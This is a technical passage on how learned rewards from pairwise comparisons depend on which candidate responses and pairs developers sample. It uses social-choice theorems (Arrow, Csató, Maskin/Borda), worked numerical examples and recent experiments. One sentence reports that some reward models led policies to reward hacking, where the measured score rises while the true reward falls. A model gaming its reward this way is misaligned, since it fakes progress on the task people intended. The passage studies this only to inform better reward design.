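Fitting a reward is also a rule of this kind, since it turns rankings into an order by reward. It breaks Arrow's condition if the fitted order of A and B can reverse while each person's preference between them stays the same. Suppose all pairs are equally frequent in the running population, and the 30% who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. This changes only their preference between A and C. A's win rate over C rises from 60% to 90%, so A's predicted win rates must now sum to 1.5 instead of 1.2, while B's still sum to 1.3. Since total wins decide the order, A moves ahead of B.

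| Comparisons | A over B | A over C | B over C | $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | – | – | 0.405 |
| All three pairs, running population | 60% | 60% | 90% | −0.15 |
| All three pairs, after 30% move C below A | 60% | 90% | 90% | 0.34 |

The top row describes a change more familiar to developers, in which C is absent altogether. Arrow's framework has a fixed set of candidates, so none can be removed. Maskin handles this by treating an absent candidate as one whom everybody ranks last. The same approach works for rewards. If everyone ranks C last, C's score falls without limit, and the gap between A and B approaches 0.405, the same gap as when C is absent. Adding a response to the candidate set is therefore a special case of people changing how they rank that response.

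B's lead in the running example's population is small, but Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can magnify reward errors that look minor.

### Comparisons between other responses

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2018) defines the independence of irrelevant matches for methods that score items from a table of results. It requires that, for any four different items $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$, changing the comparisons between $k$ and $l$ does not change the order of $i$ and $j$. The condition therefore rules out nothing when there are only three responses. It is also easier to meet than Arrow's condition, because it lets comparisons of A with C affect the order of A and B.

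To test it, add to the running population a fourth response, D, that everyone ranks next to C:

- 60% of people rank the four A, B, C, D;
- 30% rank them B, C, D, A;
- 10% rank them D, C, B, A.

Suppose developers compare all six pairs equally often. The fit then orders the responses by total wins, and a comparison between C and D adds a win to C or D but never to A or B. A's win rates sum to 1.8 and B's to 2.2, so B leads. If the 60% swap C and D at the bottom of their ranking, C's win rate over D drops from 90% to 30%. B still leads, though the gap between the learned rewards of A and B shrinks from 0.472 to 0.465. The order of A and B also stays the same when developers draw both responses independently from one distribution, because C's win rate over D doesn't affect the Borda score of A or B.

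Now suppose the developers compare only A with C, C with D, and D with B. The comparison graph is a chain, and three reward differences can fit three win rates exactly. A is above C by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, C is above D by $\ln 9 = 2.197$, and D is below B by 2.197, so A leads B by 0.405. Let the same 60% swap C and D. C is now below D by 0.847, and

$$r_A - r_B = 0.405 - 0.847 - 2.197 = -2.64.$$

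B has overtaken A by a wide margin, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, A and C, or D and B. Even if only 5% of people swap C and D, B leads by 0.06.

If the Bradley–Terry model were true, this would be sound reasoning. The developers have no direct comparison of A and B, so they can place A relative to B only through C and D. If C did worse against D while the other two links stayed the same, A would have got worse relative to B, and a direct comparison would confirm it. But in this population, A wins 60% of direct comparisons with B both before and after the swap.

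### Csató's impossibility theorem

The row sum, Csató's name for a response's wins minus its losses, always satisfies the independence of irrelevant matches. Its weakness is that it counts a win over a poor response as much as a win over an excellent one. Self-consistency, an axiom Csató takes from Chebotarev and Shamis, instead requires a method to take the strength of opponents into account. Suppose two responses have the same number of comparisons, and each comparison of the first can be matched with a different comparison of the second so that the first response always did at least as well against an opponent at least as strong. Then the first response must not rank lower, and it must rank strictly higher if any of its results was better or any of its opponents stronger. The axiom is called self-consistency because the method's own scores measure the opponents' strength.

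He proves that no scoring method is both self-consistent and independent of irrelevant matches. The proof needs only four items arranged in a ring, with each adjacent pair compared once (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1). Item 4 beats item 3, and the other three comparisons are draws.

Items 1 and 3 both faced 2 and 4. Both drew with 2, but 1 drew with 4 while 3 lost to it, so self-consistency puts 1 above 3. Items 2 and 4 both faced 1 and 3, and 4 did better, so 4 ranks above 2. Items 1 and 2 each drew twice, 1 against 2 and 4, and 2 against 1 and 3. If 2 ranked at least as high as 1, then 1 would have had the stronger opponents (2 instead of 1, and 4 instead of 3) and would have to rank above 2, which is a contradiction, so 1 must rank above 2. If the one decisive result is reversed, so that 3 beats 4, the mirror image of this argument puts 2 above 1, even though the comparison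 that changed involved neither of them.

Csató does not discuss the Bradley–Terry model, but the balance equations show that it is self-consistent. If item $i$ did at least as well as item $j$ against opponents at least as strong, but the fit scored $i$ below $j$, the model would predict a smaller chance of winning for $i$ in every matched comparison, and so fewer wins in total. This is impossible, because predicted wins equal actual wins and $i$ has at least as many as $j$. Since no self-consistent method can always satisfy the independence of irrelevant matches, a Bradley–Terry fit must sometimes break it. In the ring, with even splits in place of draws, the fit puts 1 above 2 by 0.32 when 4 has an 80% win rate over 3, and 2 above 1 by the same amount when 3 has an 80% win rate over 4.

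Each item in the ring has two comparisons, so showing every response equally often doesn't avoid the problem. It helps to compare every pair equally often, as in a round-robin tournament. Csató proves that the row sum then satisfies both axioms, as do least squares and the generalized row sum, two methods that adjust for the strength of opponents. Bradley–Terry gives the same order on these designs, since all four methods rank the items by total wins.

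He also finds a requirement weaker than a full round robin. He calls a set of items a macrovertex if each item outside it is compared equally often with every member. With least squares, comparisons among outside items cannot change the order within such a set. For a single pair, the balance equations imply the same for the Bradley–Terry fit. If developers compare A and B equally often with C, equally often with D, and so on, then whichever of A and B has more wins gets the higher reward, however often they compare C with D.

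Csató thinks self-consistency is harder to argue against than the independence of irrelevant matches. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2017) calls the independence of irrelevant comparisons a property "one would rather not have" when items face different opponents, since it means ignoring how good the opponents were. This seems right for a sparse comparison graph. Without some use of C against D, the developers in the chain could not rank A and B at all. The trouble comes from the model's assumption about what C against D implies, which can be badly wrong if the model is misspecified.

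Self-consistency also conflicts with order preservation, as Csató (2018) shows in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*. Suppose a league splits its season in half, every team plays the same number of matches, and one team ranks above another in each half. Order preservation requires the same order for the whole season. No self-consistent method can guarantee this, so such a method may rank A above B in each of two batches of comparisons but B above A when the batches are merged.

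### What Arrow's condition would cost

Arrow's theorem limits which conditions a learned reward can satisfy together. With three or more options, no rule that produces a collective ranking can meet all four of Arrow's conditions. These are that the rule works for every possible population, ranks one option above another whenever everybody does, gives no single person the power to decide every pair, and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority rule satisfies the last condition, but it gives no ranking when the majorities form a cycle.

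The proof is short for rules that treat all people alike and all options alike, as a fit with equal frequencies does. Under Arrow's condition, such a rule can only look at the percentage of people who prefer one option to the other. Take three equal groups that rank the options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Whatever the rule does with a two-thirds majority, it must do three times here. If the majority wins, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, which is a cycle, and if the minority wins, the cycle runs the other way. So the rule must treat a two-thirds majority as a tie, in this population and, by Arrow's condition, in every other. Now take three equal groups that rank the options X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; and Y, X, Z. Two-thirds prefer X to Y and two-thirds prefer Y to Z, so both pairs tie, and X must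 tie with Z. But everybody in this population prefers X to Z. (Maskin uses the same three-way symmetry as a step in his own proof.)

No change to the loss function can therefore give a reward that satisfies Arrow's condition for every population, unless it abandons unanimity or equal treatment. This is a reason not to treat the reversal of A and B as a bug that better engineering would remove, though the reversal is still a concern. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Arrow-style impossibilities as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for learned systems. The theorem requires its conditions to hold for every possible population, while a developer deals with only one. It also doesn't show how often reversals happen or how much they matter.

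### Whether third options carry information

Maskin argues that Arrow asked for too much. He treats where people rank a third option as evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the other two. In the running example, 30% of people rank B first, C second and A third. Because they place C between B and A, their ranking suggests that they care more about the difference between A and B than the 60% who rank A directly above B. On this view, C is relevant to the order of A and B, and there is good reason for the fitted reward to put B first.

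The inference assumes only that an observer who knows nothing about the options considers any assignment of utilities to them just as likely if the options are relabelled. Given three utilities, the gap between the highest and the lowest is larger than either gap between neighbours. So the expected difference between A and B is larger if C lies between them than if it does not. Maskin prefers such inferences to asking people how strongly they feel. Offering someone tea and coffee can test their claim to prefer tea, but he knows of no similar experiment for strength of preference, and people would have an incentive to exaggerate.

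Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. Under modified independence, the collective order of two options must stay the same if each person keeps the same order of the two and the same number of other options between them. This still rules out spoilers like Rubio, whom no voter in that example ranked between Kasich and Trump. It permits the reversal in the running population, because the 30% who moved C below A no longer rank it between B and A. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies modified independence and five milder conditions, including equal treatment of people and of options. A reward fitted to pairs that are compared equally often gives the Borda order, so it also satisfies modified independence.

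Modified independence alone doesn't single out Borda's rule. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy it, treat voters and candidates equally and respect unanimity, but are far from Borda's. Maskin excludes them by requiring that if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top candidate must also win when the groups vote together. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's theorem for more than three candidates and finitely many voters.

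The argument works less well for learned rewards than for elections, because the developer supplies the third options. Suppose developers draw responses independently, with probability $D_k$ for response $k$. A person who prefers B to A then adds to B's lead in Borda score

$$\frac{D_A + D_B}{2} + \sum_{k \text{ between}} D_k,$$

where the sum runs over the responses that this person ranks between the two. The fit measures the strength of a preference by how often the developers happened to sample something in the gap. With equal frequencies, each of the 30% who rank B, C, A counts 2/3 towards B, while everyone else counts 1/3 towards their own side, and B leads. If C makes up 10% of the draws and A and B share the rest equally, the 30% count 0.55 each against 0.45 for the others, and A leads. Nobody feels any differently about A and B.

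Maskin defends his assumption about relabelling by imagining that society adopts the rule before it knows which options will arise. But a developer's candidates come from a language model, which often produces several versions of the same answer. Everyone in the running example's population ranks B and C next to each other, as people would if C were a slightly worse rewrite of B. In that case, the 30% rank C between B and A because C resembles B, regardless of how much they dislike A. The developer has then lifted B above A by adding a slightly worse copy of B. Maskin's reading is easier to defend when the candidates are varied and developers fix the procedure for drawing them in advance.

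According to *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022), Arrow's main argument for his condition was the need to prevent agenda manipulation, in which someone steers a decision by controlling which options are considered. Developers control the agenda completely and can steer the result without meaning to.

Survey data suggest that the effect can also occur in real populations. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and computed Borda scores from these rewards. When all four answers were equally frequent, the third answer had the highest score, although every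 group ranked it second or third. Changing the frequencies by moving 20% of the probability from some answers to others gave a different answer the highest score. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the rewards come from a fitted choice model instead of actual comparisons between answers. The example therefore shows that real opinions can produce such a reversal, but not how common reversals are. Shirali and colleagues report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

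## Choosing the candidate responses

Before collecting comparisons, developers have to decide which responses can appear and how often. The effect of that choice is easiest to calculate if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one distribution $D$, because the learned reward then ranks responses in the Borda order for $D$.

### The share of C at which A and B change places

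For any two responses $i$ and $j$, the difference in Borda score is

$$\text{Borda}(i)-\text{Borda}(j)=(D_i+D_j)\big(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\big)+\sum_{k\neq i,j}D_k\,(p_{ik}-p_{jk}).$$

The first term comes from the contest between $i$ and $j$ (with half a win when a response meets itself), and the second from how each of them does against everything else. In the running population, 60% of people prefer A to B, which is 10 points more than an even split. Against C, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 90%, so B does 30 points better. If C makes up a share $c$ of the draws, A's lead over B is

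$$0.1\,(1-c)-0.3\,c=0.1-0.4\,c.$$

A therefore has a higher reward than B exactly when C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses. The split of the remaining samples between A and B does not affect their order, but it slightly changes the gap between their rewards. The table assumes an equal split.

| Share of C | $r_A-r_B$ | Effect of training on the odds of A against B ($\beta=0.1$) |
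|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.405 | multiplied by 58 |
| 10% | 0.25 | multiplied by 12 |
| 25% | 0 | unchanged |
| 33% | −0.15 | divided by 4.3 |
| 60% | −0.68 | divided by 860 |

How often a model produces C matters, even though C has the lowest reward wherever it appears. Given the same people's preferences, a model that produces C 10% of the time and one that produces it 60% of the time lead to nearly opposite policies.

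### Shirali and colleagues' example and survey case

With three responses, the formula always gives a threshold of this kind. If the fraction of people who prefer $i$ to $j$ exceeds one half by $m$, and $j$'s win rate against the third response exceeds $i$'s by $g$, the order of $i$ and $j$ reverses when the third response's share passes $m/(m+g)$. In the running population, this threshold is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$.

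The threshold can be much lower. In Shirali and colleagues' two-type example, the three responses have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for half the people and 3, 9 and 4 for the rest. The first two responses nearly tie, so $m$ is only 0.0021. The first response beats the third 57.5% of the time and the second beats it 52.0% of the time, so $g$ is 0.0545. The threshold is therefore $0.0021/0.0566=0.037$, and raising the third response's share from 0.02 to 0.04 crosses it.

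This reversal is tiny. At a share of 0.04 the first response leads by about 0.0006, and the developers would need more than ten million comparisons to bring the standard error down to that size. With equal shares the lead grows to 0.067, enough to roughly double the odds of the first response against the second at $\beta=0.1$. The effect is larger in a variant by Shirali and colleagues, who replace the third response with one that both types give a reward of 2, so that it is neither type's favourite. The threshold then falls below 1%, and with equal shares the first response leads by 0.32, which multiplies its odds against the second by about 24.

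Their survey case on electric vehicles uses real data from the 5,101 people in the Pew survey: the share of each party group (45% Republican, 48% Democratic, 7% neither or no answer) that chose each of the four answers. Shirali and colleagues derive rewards from these shares by assuming Luce's axiom within each group, then use the rewards to calculate what percentage of people would prefer one answer to another. The distributions of rival answers are hypothetical.

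The change that puts a different answer first measures 0.2 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four probabilities. This is a large shift for four answers that start at 25% each, but two language models could easily differ by more. Shirali and colleagues also use linear programming on the table of win rates to find the smallest shift from equal shares that reverses the order of any given pair of options. For A and B in the running population, that shift is 0.083, since C only has to fall from a third to a quarter.

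For most of the survey questions they examined, however, the Borda order matched the order by average reward, possibly because the party groups answered so similarly. Candidate frequencies cannot change the order if every group has the same rewards, so they are likely to matter most on divisive prompts.

### What each source of candidates measures against

If developers sample from the starting model, the one they are about to train, the reward reflects how often people prefer a response to what that model already produces. This frequency is the response's Borda score. Halpern and colleagues' result implies that the higher a response's score, the more the best policy increases its probability relative to the starting model. The reward is a sensible measure of improvement for the first steps of training, but later it still compares responses with ones the policy may have stopped producing.

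Sampling from several models gives a wider range of responses to compare, but the learned rewards then depend on each model's share of the pool. Suppose one model produces C 10% of the time and another produces it 40% of the time. Rewards fitted to the first model's responses rank A above B, and rewards fitted to the second's rank B above A. An equal mixture brings C to 25%, and A and B tie. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because ten paraphrases of C raise its share just as ten copies would. A reward fitted to a varied pool is less likely to have to score a completely unfamiliar response when the policy changes, but the pool is an average over models, and the policy may come to resemble none of them.

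Responses from other models can be very different from the policy's own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two kinds of response on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting policy gave its own samples a higher probability than the dataset's responses in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Developers can also sample candidates from the policy being trained and refresh them as it changes. The reward then measures a response against what the policy currently produces, so the standard rises as the policy improves. *PILAF* (2025) uses a version of this method in which some comparisons are between two responses from the current policy. Others are between responses from two variants of the policy, one shifted further towards responses it already favours and one shifted away from them. *PILAF* presents this scheme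 as optimal both for improving the policy and for estimating the reward. But because the two responses can come from different distributions, not every response is compared with the same mix of alternatives, and a standard fit to these comparisons need not follow a Borda order.

Edited or deliberately poor responses give developers the most control. If everyone ranks a poor response last, it adds the same amount to every other response's Borda score, so it uses up labels without changing their order. But a poor response can also change the order of the others, as C does when it comes last overall but allows B to lead A. Comparing a response with an edited version of itself measures the effect of the edit, such as removing a caveat. This gives little information about how the response would fare against the other answers a policy might give, and even less once the policy stops making the mistakes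 that the developers introduced.

### What happens when the policy moves

In the running population, training on the learned reward can change which responses are compared next and so reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often. The fit puts B ahead of A by 0.15 because B does so well against C. Training with $\beta=0.1$ then gives a policy that produces B 81% of the time, A 19%, and C less than once in 100,000 responses. If the developers collect new comparisons from this policy, nearly all of them are between A and B, and a reward fitted to them puts A ahead by 0.405.

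*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this loop in a model with arbitrary win rates and independently drawn responses. The trained policy can supply the next responses to compare, and it can also become the next reference model. In the running population, the second round favours A with either reference. The new policy prefers A by odds of about 58 to 1 if the developers keep the original reference, and about 13 to 1 if the trained policy becomes the reference, because training then has to overcome the first round's push towards B. Developers who stopped after the first round would have a policy that favours B and would not notice a problem.

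Refreshing the candidates does not always lead to a stable answer. Suppose majority preferences form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. When the policy produces mostly X, the new comparisons favour Z. Once it produces mostly Z, they favour Y, and once it produces mostly Y, they favour X again. Each reward correctly matches preferences over the current candidates, but the sequence of rewards may never settle.

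Filtering the samples can have the same effect as changing the policy. In best-of-$N$ sampling, developers draw $N$ responses and keep the one that scores highest under an existing reward. Suppose they apply the first reward above, which ranks B, A, C, to pairs of draws from the starting model. They keep C only if both draws are C, so its share falls from a third to a ninth. A reward fitted to comparisons between the kept responses puts A first, although the reward used for filtering puts B first. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise concludes that how developers construct preference data affects both which reward they learn and how efficiently they learn it.

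Drift can cause a second problem even without disagreement, because the reward model may have to extrapolate to responses unlike any it has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training responses and on the optimized policy's. For example, a model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality may fail when the policy starts producing very long answers. Even small changes to the text can matter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly cautions that its reference evaluator's agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories does not establish that the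 evaluator is reliable on later policy outputs.

### Experiments that change only the source

Several recent experiments vary where the candidates come from while holding the labelling and training method fixed. Only two of them fit a separate reward model. These two show how well a reward fitted to candidates from one source works on candidates from another, but they cannot show reversals caused by disagreement between people, because each uses one automated labeller.

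*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) has the cleanest design. It compares five reward models trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss on pairs labelled by an existing reward model, ArmoRM. The starting policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, supplied the training pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and UltraFeedback supplied the rest. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which a trained model agrees with ArmoRM.

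| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Each source gives the best accuracy on its own kind of response, but taking a quarter of the prompts from UltraFeedback lowers accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points and raises it on the others by 10.2 points. A developer who expects the policy to change would probably accept that trade-off.

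The experiment then trained the policy on each reward. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Low accuracy may not be the only cause, because the variance of the rewards across the policy's responses also fell, from 0.630 with only the policy's pairs to 0.314 with none of them. The paper proves that low variance slows training even if every ranking is correct.

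*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested whether responses from a much stronger model would help. It trained reward models for health questions on pairs from the starting policy (Qwen3-8B-Base), on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or on both. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs and judged the final policies. HealthBench, a benchmark for health answers, provided a second measure.

| Source of the pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
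|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The stronger model's responses did worse on both measures when used alone. Adding them to the policy's own responses raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score essentially unchanged, even though the combined set contained more data. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the extra pairs trained the reward to favour superficial features that the judge prefers. This is plausible because the judge was also the labeller, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The paper notes that others have trained good reward models on other models' responses, using far larger datasets of up to 20 million samples.

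Strong responses were more useful when the same paper replaced the reward model with a checklist of criteria that a language model writes and revises. Revising the checklist with a pair of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy on high-quality responses from 40.3% to 45.8%, while a pair from a weaker Gemini model raised it to 42.2%. On low-quality responses, the weaker pair helped slightly more. The value of a candidate may therefore depend on both the kind of evaluator that learns from it and the responses that the evaluator must later tell apart.

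Experiments with DPO give mixed results, and they are harder to interpret because the candidates both determine the implied reward and serve as the policy's training examples.

- *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from another model, aya-3B, and kept everything else fixed. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often flat or slightly negative, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses won in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who produced the responses rather than their quality, noting that aya-3B did learn from its own responses. But responses that are good enough to improve a small model may still be too weak for a larger one.
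- *InCo-DPO* (2025) found the opposite for a Mistral model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a significantly higher win rate than the model's own pairs. For two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the outside responses did worse.
- *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that the source matters most for tasks with objectively correct answers, such as maths, and makes little difference for open-ended ones such as creative writing. It reports results that support this.

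These findings are evidence against a universal rule such as "always use the policy's own samples". Including some of them is a good default, because the reward will have to score responses like them. Beyond that, the best source seems to depend on the starting model's capability, the task and how much data the developers can afford. None of these experiments establishes which alternatives should be used to measure people's preferences when people disagree.

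### Stating the rivals, then sampling them

That choice is a judgement about what the reward is for. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, face a similar problem when they look for statements that a divided group can accept. Their method lets a group of voters block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, so the distribution of alternatives affects how much influence each group has. They argue that this distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest generating the alternatives with a base model, which may be more politically moderate than a model after further training, or with a model fine-tuned for neutrality. In their experiments, they draw a random voter's characteristics and ask a language model to answer from that person's perspective.

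The last option could suit a reward for contested questions, because the rivals would represent the population instead of one model's habits, though it relies on the language model to imitate people well. For other uses, the developers can start by asking what a user would receive if the policy did not give this response. If the reward will choose between several samples from a deployed model, the rivals are that model's samples under the prompts and settings used in deployment. If the reward will train a policy over a long run, the important rivals include responses that the policy will produce near the end. Nobody can sample these at the start, so the developers have to collect comparisons in rounds and decide whether to keep using the earlier ones. In the running population, pooling equal numbers of comparisons from the starting model and the first trained policy puts A ahead by 0.23,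 which differs from the result for either set of rivals alone.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* similarly recommends shaping the sampling distribution around the comparisons that matter where the reward will be used. For A and B, this means deciding, before collecting any labels, how often C is a realistic alternative. If C is a common answer that users would otherwise get, its share of the samples should be high, and B's strength against it is a good reason to rank B first. If C is left over from an early model, its share should be close to zero. If the shares turn out to be wrong, the developers may be able to reweight the comparisons, but reweighting can't add comparisons with a response they never sampled.

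## Choosing which pairs to compare and how often

Ten candidate responses form 45 pairs, and developers rarely have enough labels to cover all of them well. Even when the candidates are fixed, the choice of pairs affects how precisely the reward is estimated. If the reward model is misspecified, the choice also affects which reward the fit converges to as the number of labels grows.

### When the fit has a finite answer

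A finite fit requires a connected graph, but a connected graph isn't always enough. Ford found the exact condition in 1957, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives it in two equivalent forms. One is that however the responses are split into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. The other is that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

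Suppose developers collect 30 comparisons from the running population, 15 of A with B and 15 of B with C. A beats B nine times and loses six, while B beats C all 15 times. C has no wins, so Ford's condition fails when the first group contains only C, and C's score falls without limit. The gap between A and B remains finite, at $\ln(9/6) = 0.405$. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a graph-based procedure for analysing data sets like this one, in which some estimated win rates are exactly 0 or 1.

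This failure is fairly likely. Only 10% of people prefer C to B, so C loses all 15 of its comparisons with B 21% of the time. If the developers instead spread the 30 comparisons evenly over all three pairs, Ford's condition fails only 0.2% of the time, because C is also compared with A and wins 40% of those comparisons on average. With only one comparison per pair, the condition holds only if the three labels form a cycle. This happens 24% of the time and makes all three scores equal.

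Comparisons on lopsided pairs do little to make Ford's condition hold. Bong and Rinaldo weight each comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate, so a comparison on a 90–10 pair counts 0.09 and one on an even pair counts 0.25. They prove that the condition holds with high probability if the graph is well enough connected after this weighting. A penalty on the squared scores always gives a finite fit, but when the condition fails, the penalty determines how far C's score falls below the others.

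### Precision when the model is correct

If the Bradley–Terry model is true and Ford's condition holds, the graph affects precision in two ways. Han and colleagues measure one with the effective resistance between two responses and the other with the spectral gap of the whole graph.

We can again treat the comparison graph as an electrical network in which each line has conductance $n_{ij}$. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the voltage difference between $i$ and $j$ when one unit of current enters at $i$ and leaves at $j$. For simple graphs, two rules from circuit theory are enough to find it. Resistances in series add, and so do conductances in parallel. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) uses these rules for the same purpose.

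The spectral gap $\lambda$ is the smallest value of

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

over all assignments of numbers $v_i$ to the responses that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one. It is small when few comparisons connect two large parts of the graph.

Suppose there are $n$ responses, the true scores $r^*$ stay within a fixed range, and $\lambda$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. Han and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 1/n^2$, all pairs satisfy

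$$\big|(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) - (r_i^* - r_j^*)\big| \le K\left(\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the fitted score and $K$ depends only on the range of the true scores. The first term is specific to the pair, and the second is the same for every pair. Since the theorem doesn't give a numerical value for $K$, the bound is useful for comparing designs but cannot tell developers how many labels to buy. With a fixed number of responses and many comparisons, a simpler calculation can. If all responses are equally good, the standard error of a score difference is about $2\sqrt{R_{ij}}$.

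Suppose developers have ten responses and can collect 900 comparisons. They can divide the comparisons equally among all 45 pairs (a complete graph), compare nine responses with a tenth, called the hub (a star), or place the ten in a line and compare only neighbours (a chain).

| Design | Comparisons per pair used | Effective resistance | Standard error | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 20 | 0.01 for every pair | 0.20 | 200 |
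| Star | 100 | 0.01 with the hub; 0.02 for other pairs | 0.20; 0.28 | 100 |
| Chain | 100 | 0.01 for neighbours; 0.09 for the two ends | 0.20; 0.60 | 9.8 |

Resistances in series add, and each line in the star and the chain has resistance 1/100. Two responses in the star are at most two lines apart, so the resistance between them is at most 0.02. The ends of the chain are nine lines apart, so the resistance between them is 0.09. In the complete graph, the direct line between $i$ and $j$ has conductance 20. Each of the other eight responses adds a path of two lines in series, with conductance 10. These eight responses have the same voltage by symmetry, so no current flows between them and the lines connecting them can be ignored. The total conductance is $20 + 8 \times 10 = 100$, which gives a resistance of 0.01.

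A better method of fitting rewards cannot make up for a poor comparison graph. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) finds that, given enough comparisons, error depends on the square root of the graph's resistance, and proves a lower bound on the error of any algorithm.

When the graph is well connected, resistance depends mostly on how often each response appears. Han and colleagues show that if each pair is compared at most once, $R_{ij}$ is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons that include $i$. Developers who trust the model can then give every response enough comparisons without worrying much about which other responses it is compared with.

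The second term of the bound can matter too. Han and colleagues consider an example in which people never compare two responses directly, but compare each of them $L$ times with every one of $n-2$ others. The resistance between the two falls as $n$ grows. Their true scores are $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$, and all the others are zero. The standard error of the difference is then about $3/\sqrt{(n-2)L}$, but the fit also overstates the difference by about $3/(4L)$, whatever the value of $n$. With $L = 100$ and 10,000 others, the standard error is 0.003 and the bias is 0.0075, so a confidence interval based on resistance alone would usually miss the true difference.

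The circuit also shows where a fitted difference comes from. In the complete graph above, the direct line between responses $i$ and $j$ carries $20 \times 0.01 = 20\%$ of the current, and each detour through one of the other eight responses carries 10%. When all the win rates are close to even, these percentages are also approximately the weights that the fit gives each route. People's direct choices between $i$ and $j$ then determine only about a fifth of the fitted difference, and comparisons with the other eight responses determine the rest. Those comparisons add useful information if the model is correct, but they let irrelevant responses affect the result if it is wrong.

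### Comparing two of the three pairs

If developers compare only two of the three pairs in the running example's population, the fit matches both win rates exactly, and adding the two fitted score differences gives the third.

| Pairs compared | Fitted differences | Implied for the missing pair | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | $r_A-r_B=\ln 1.5$; $r_B-r_C=\ln 9$ | 93% prefer A to C | 60% |
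| A–B and A–C | $r_A-r_B=\ln 1.5$; $r_A-r_C=\ln 1.5$ | 50% prefer B to C | 90% |
| A–C and B–C | $r_A-r_C=\ln 1.5$; $r_B-r_C=\ln 9$ | 86% prefer B to A | 40% |

The first design gives the same 93% as the earlier calculation. In the second, B and C are equally far below A, so they tie. In the third, the odds of B over A are $9/1.5 = 6$, which corresponds to a probability of $6/7 = 86\%$ and a reward difference of $\ln 6 = 1.79$. Training on that reward with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of B against A by $6^{10}$, about 60 million, although most people prefer A.

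Changing how often people compare each of the two pairs would not change these limits. A graph without loops has as many lines as independent score differences, so the fit matches every win rate and the counts affect only the noise. If the graph has a loop, the counts can also change the limits.

### How often to compare A with B

When people compare all three pairs equally often, B's learned reward is 0.15 higher than A's. More comparisons of A with B can reverse this order, and the balance equations show how many are needed.

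Suppose the rewards of A and B are equal. The fit then predicts that A wins half its comparisons with B, which is $0.1\,n_{AB}$ fewer than it does win. To keep A's total correct, the fit must overstate A's wins over C by the same number. Likewise, it overstates B's wins over A by $0.1\,n_{AB}$ and must understate B's wins over C by that number. Because A and B have equal rewards, they have the same predicted win rate $q$ against C, so

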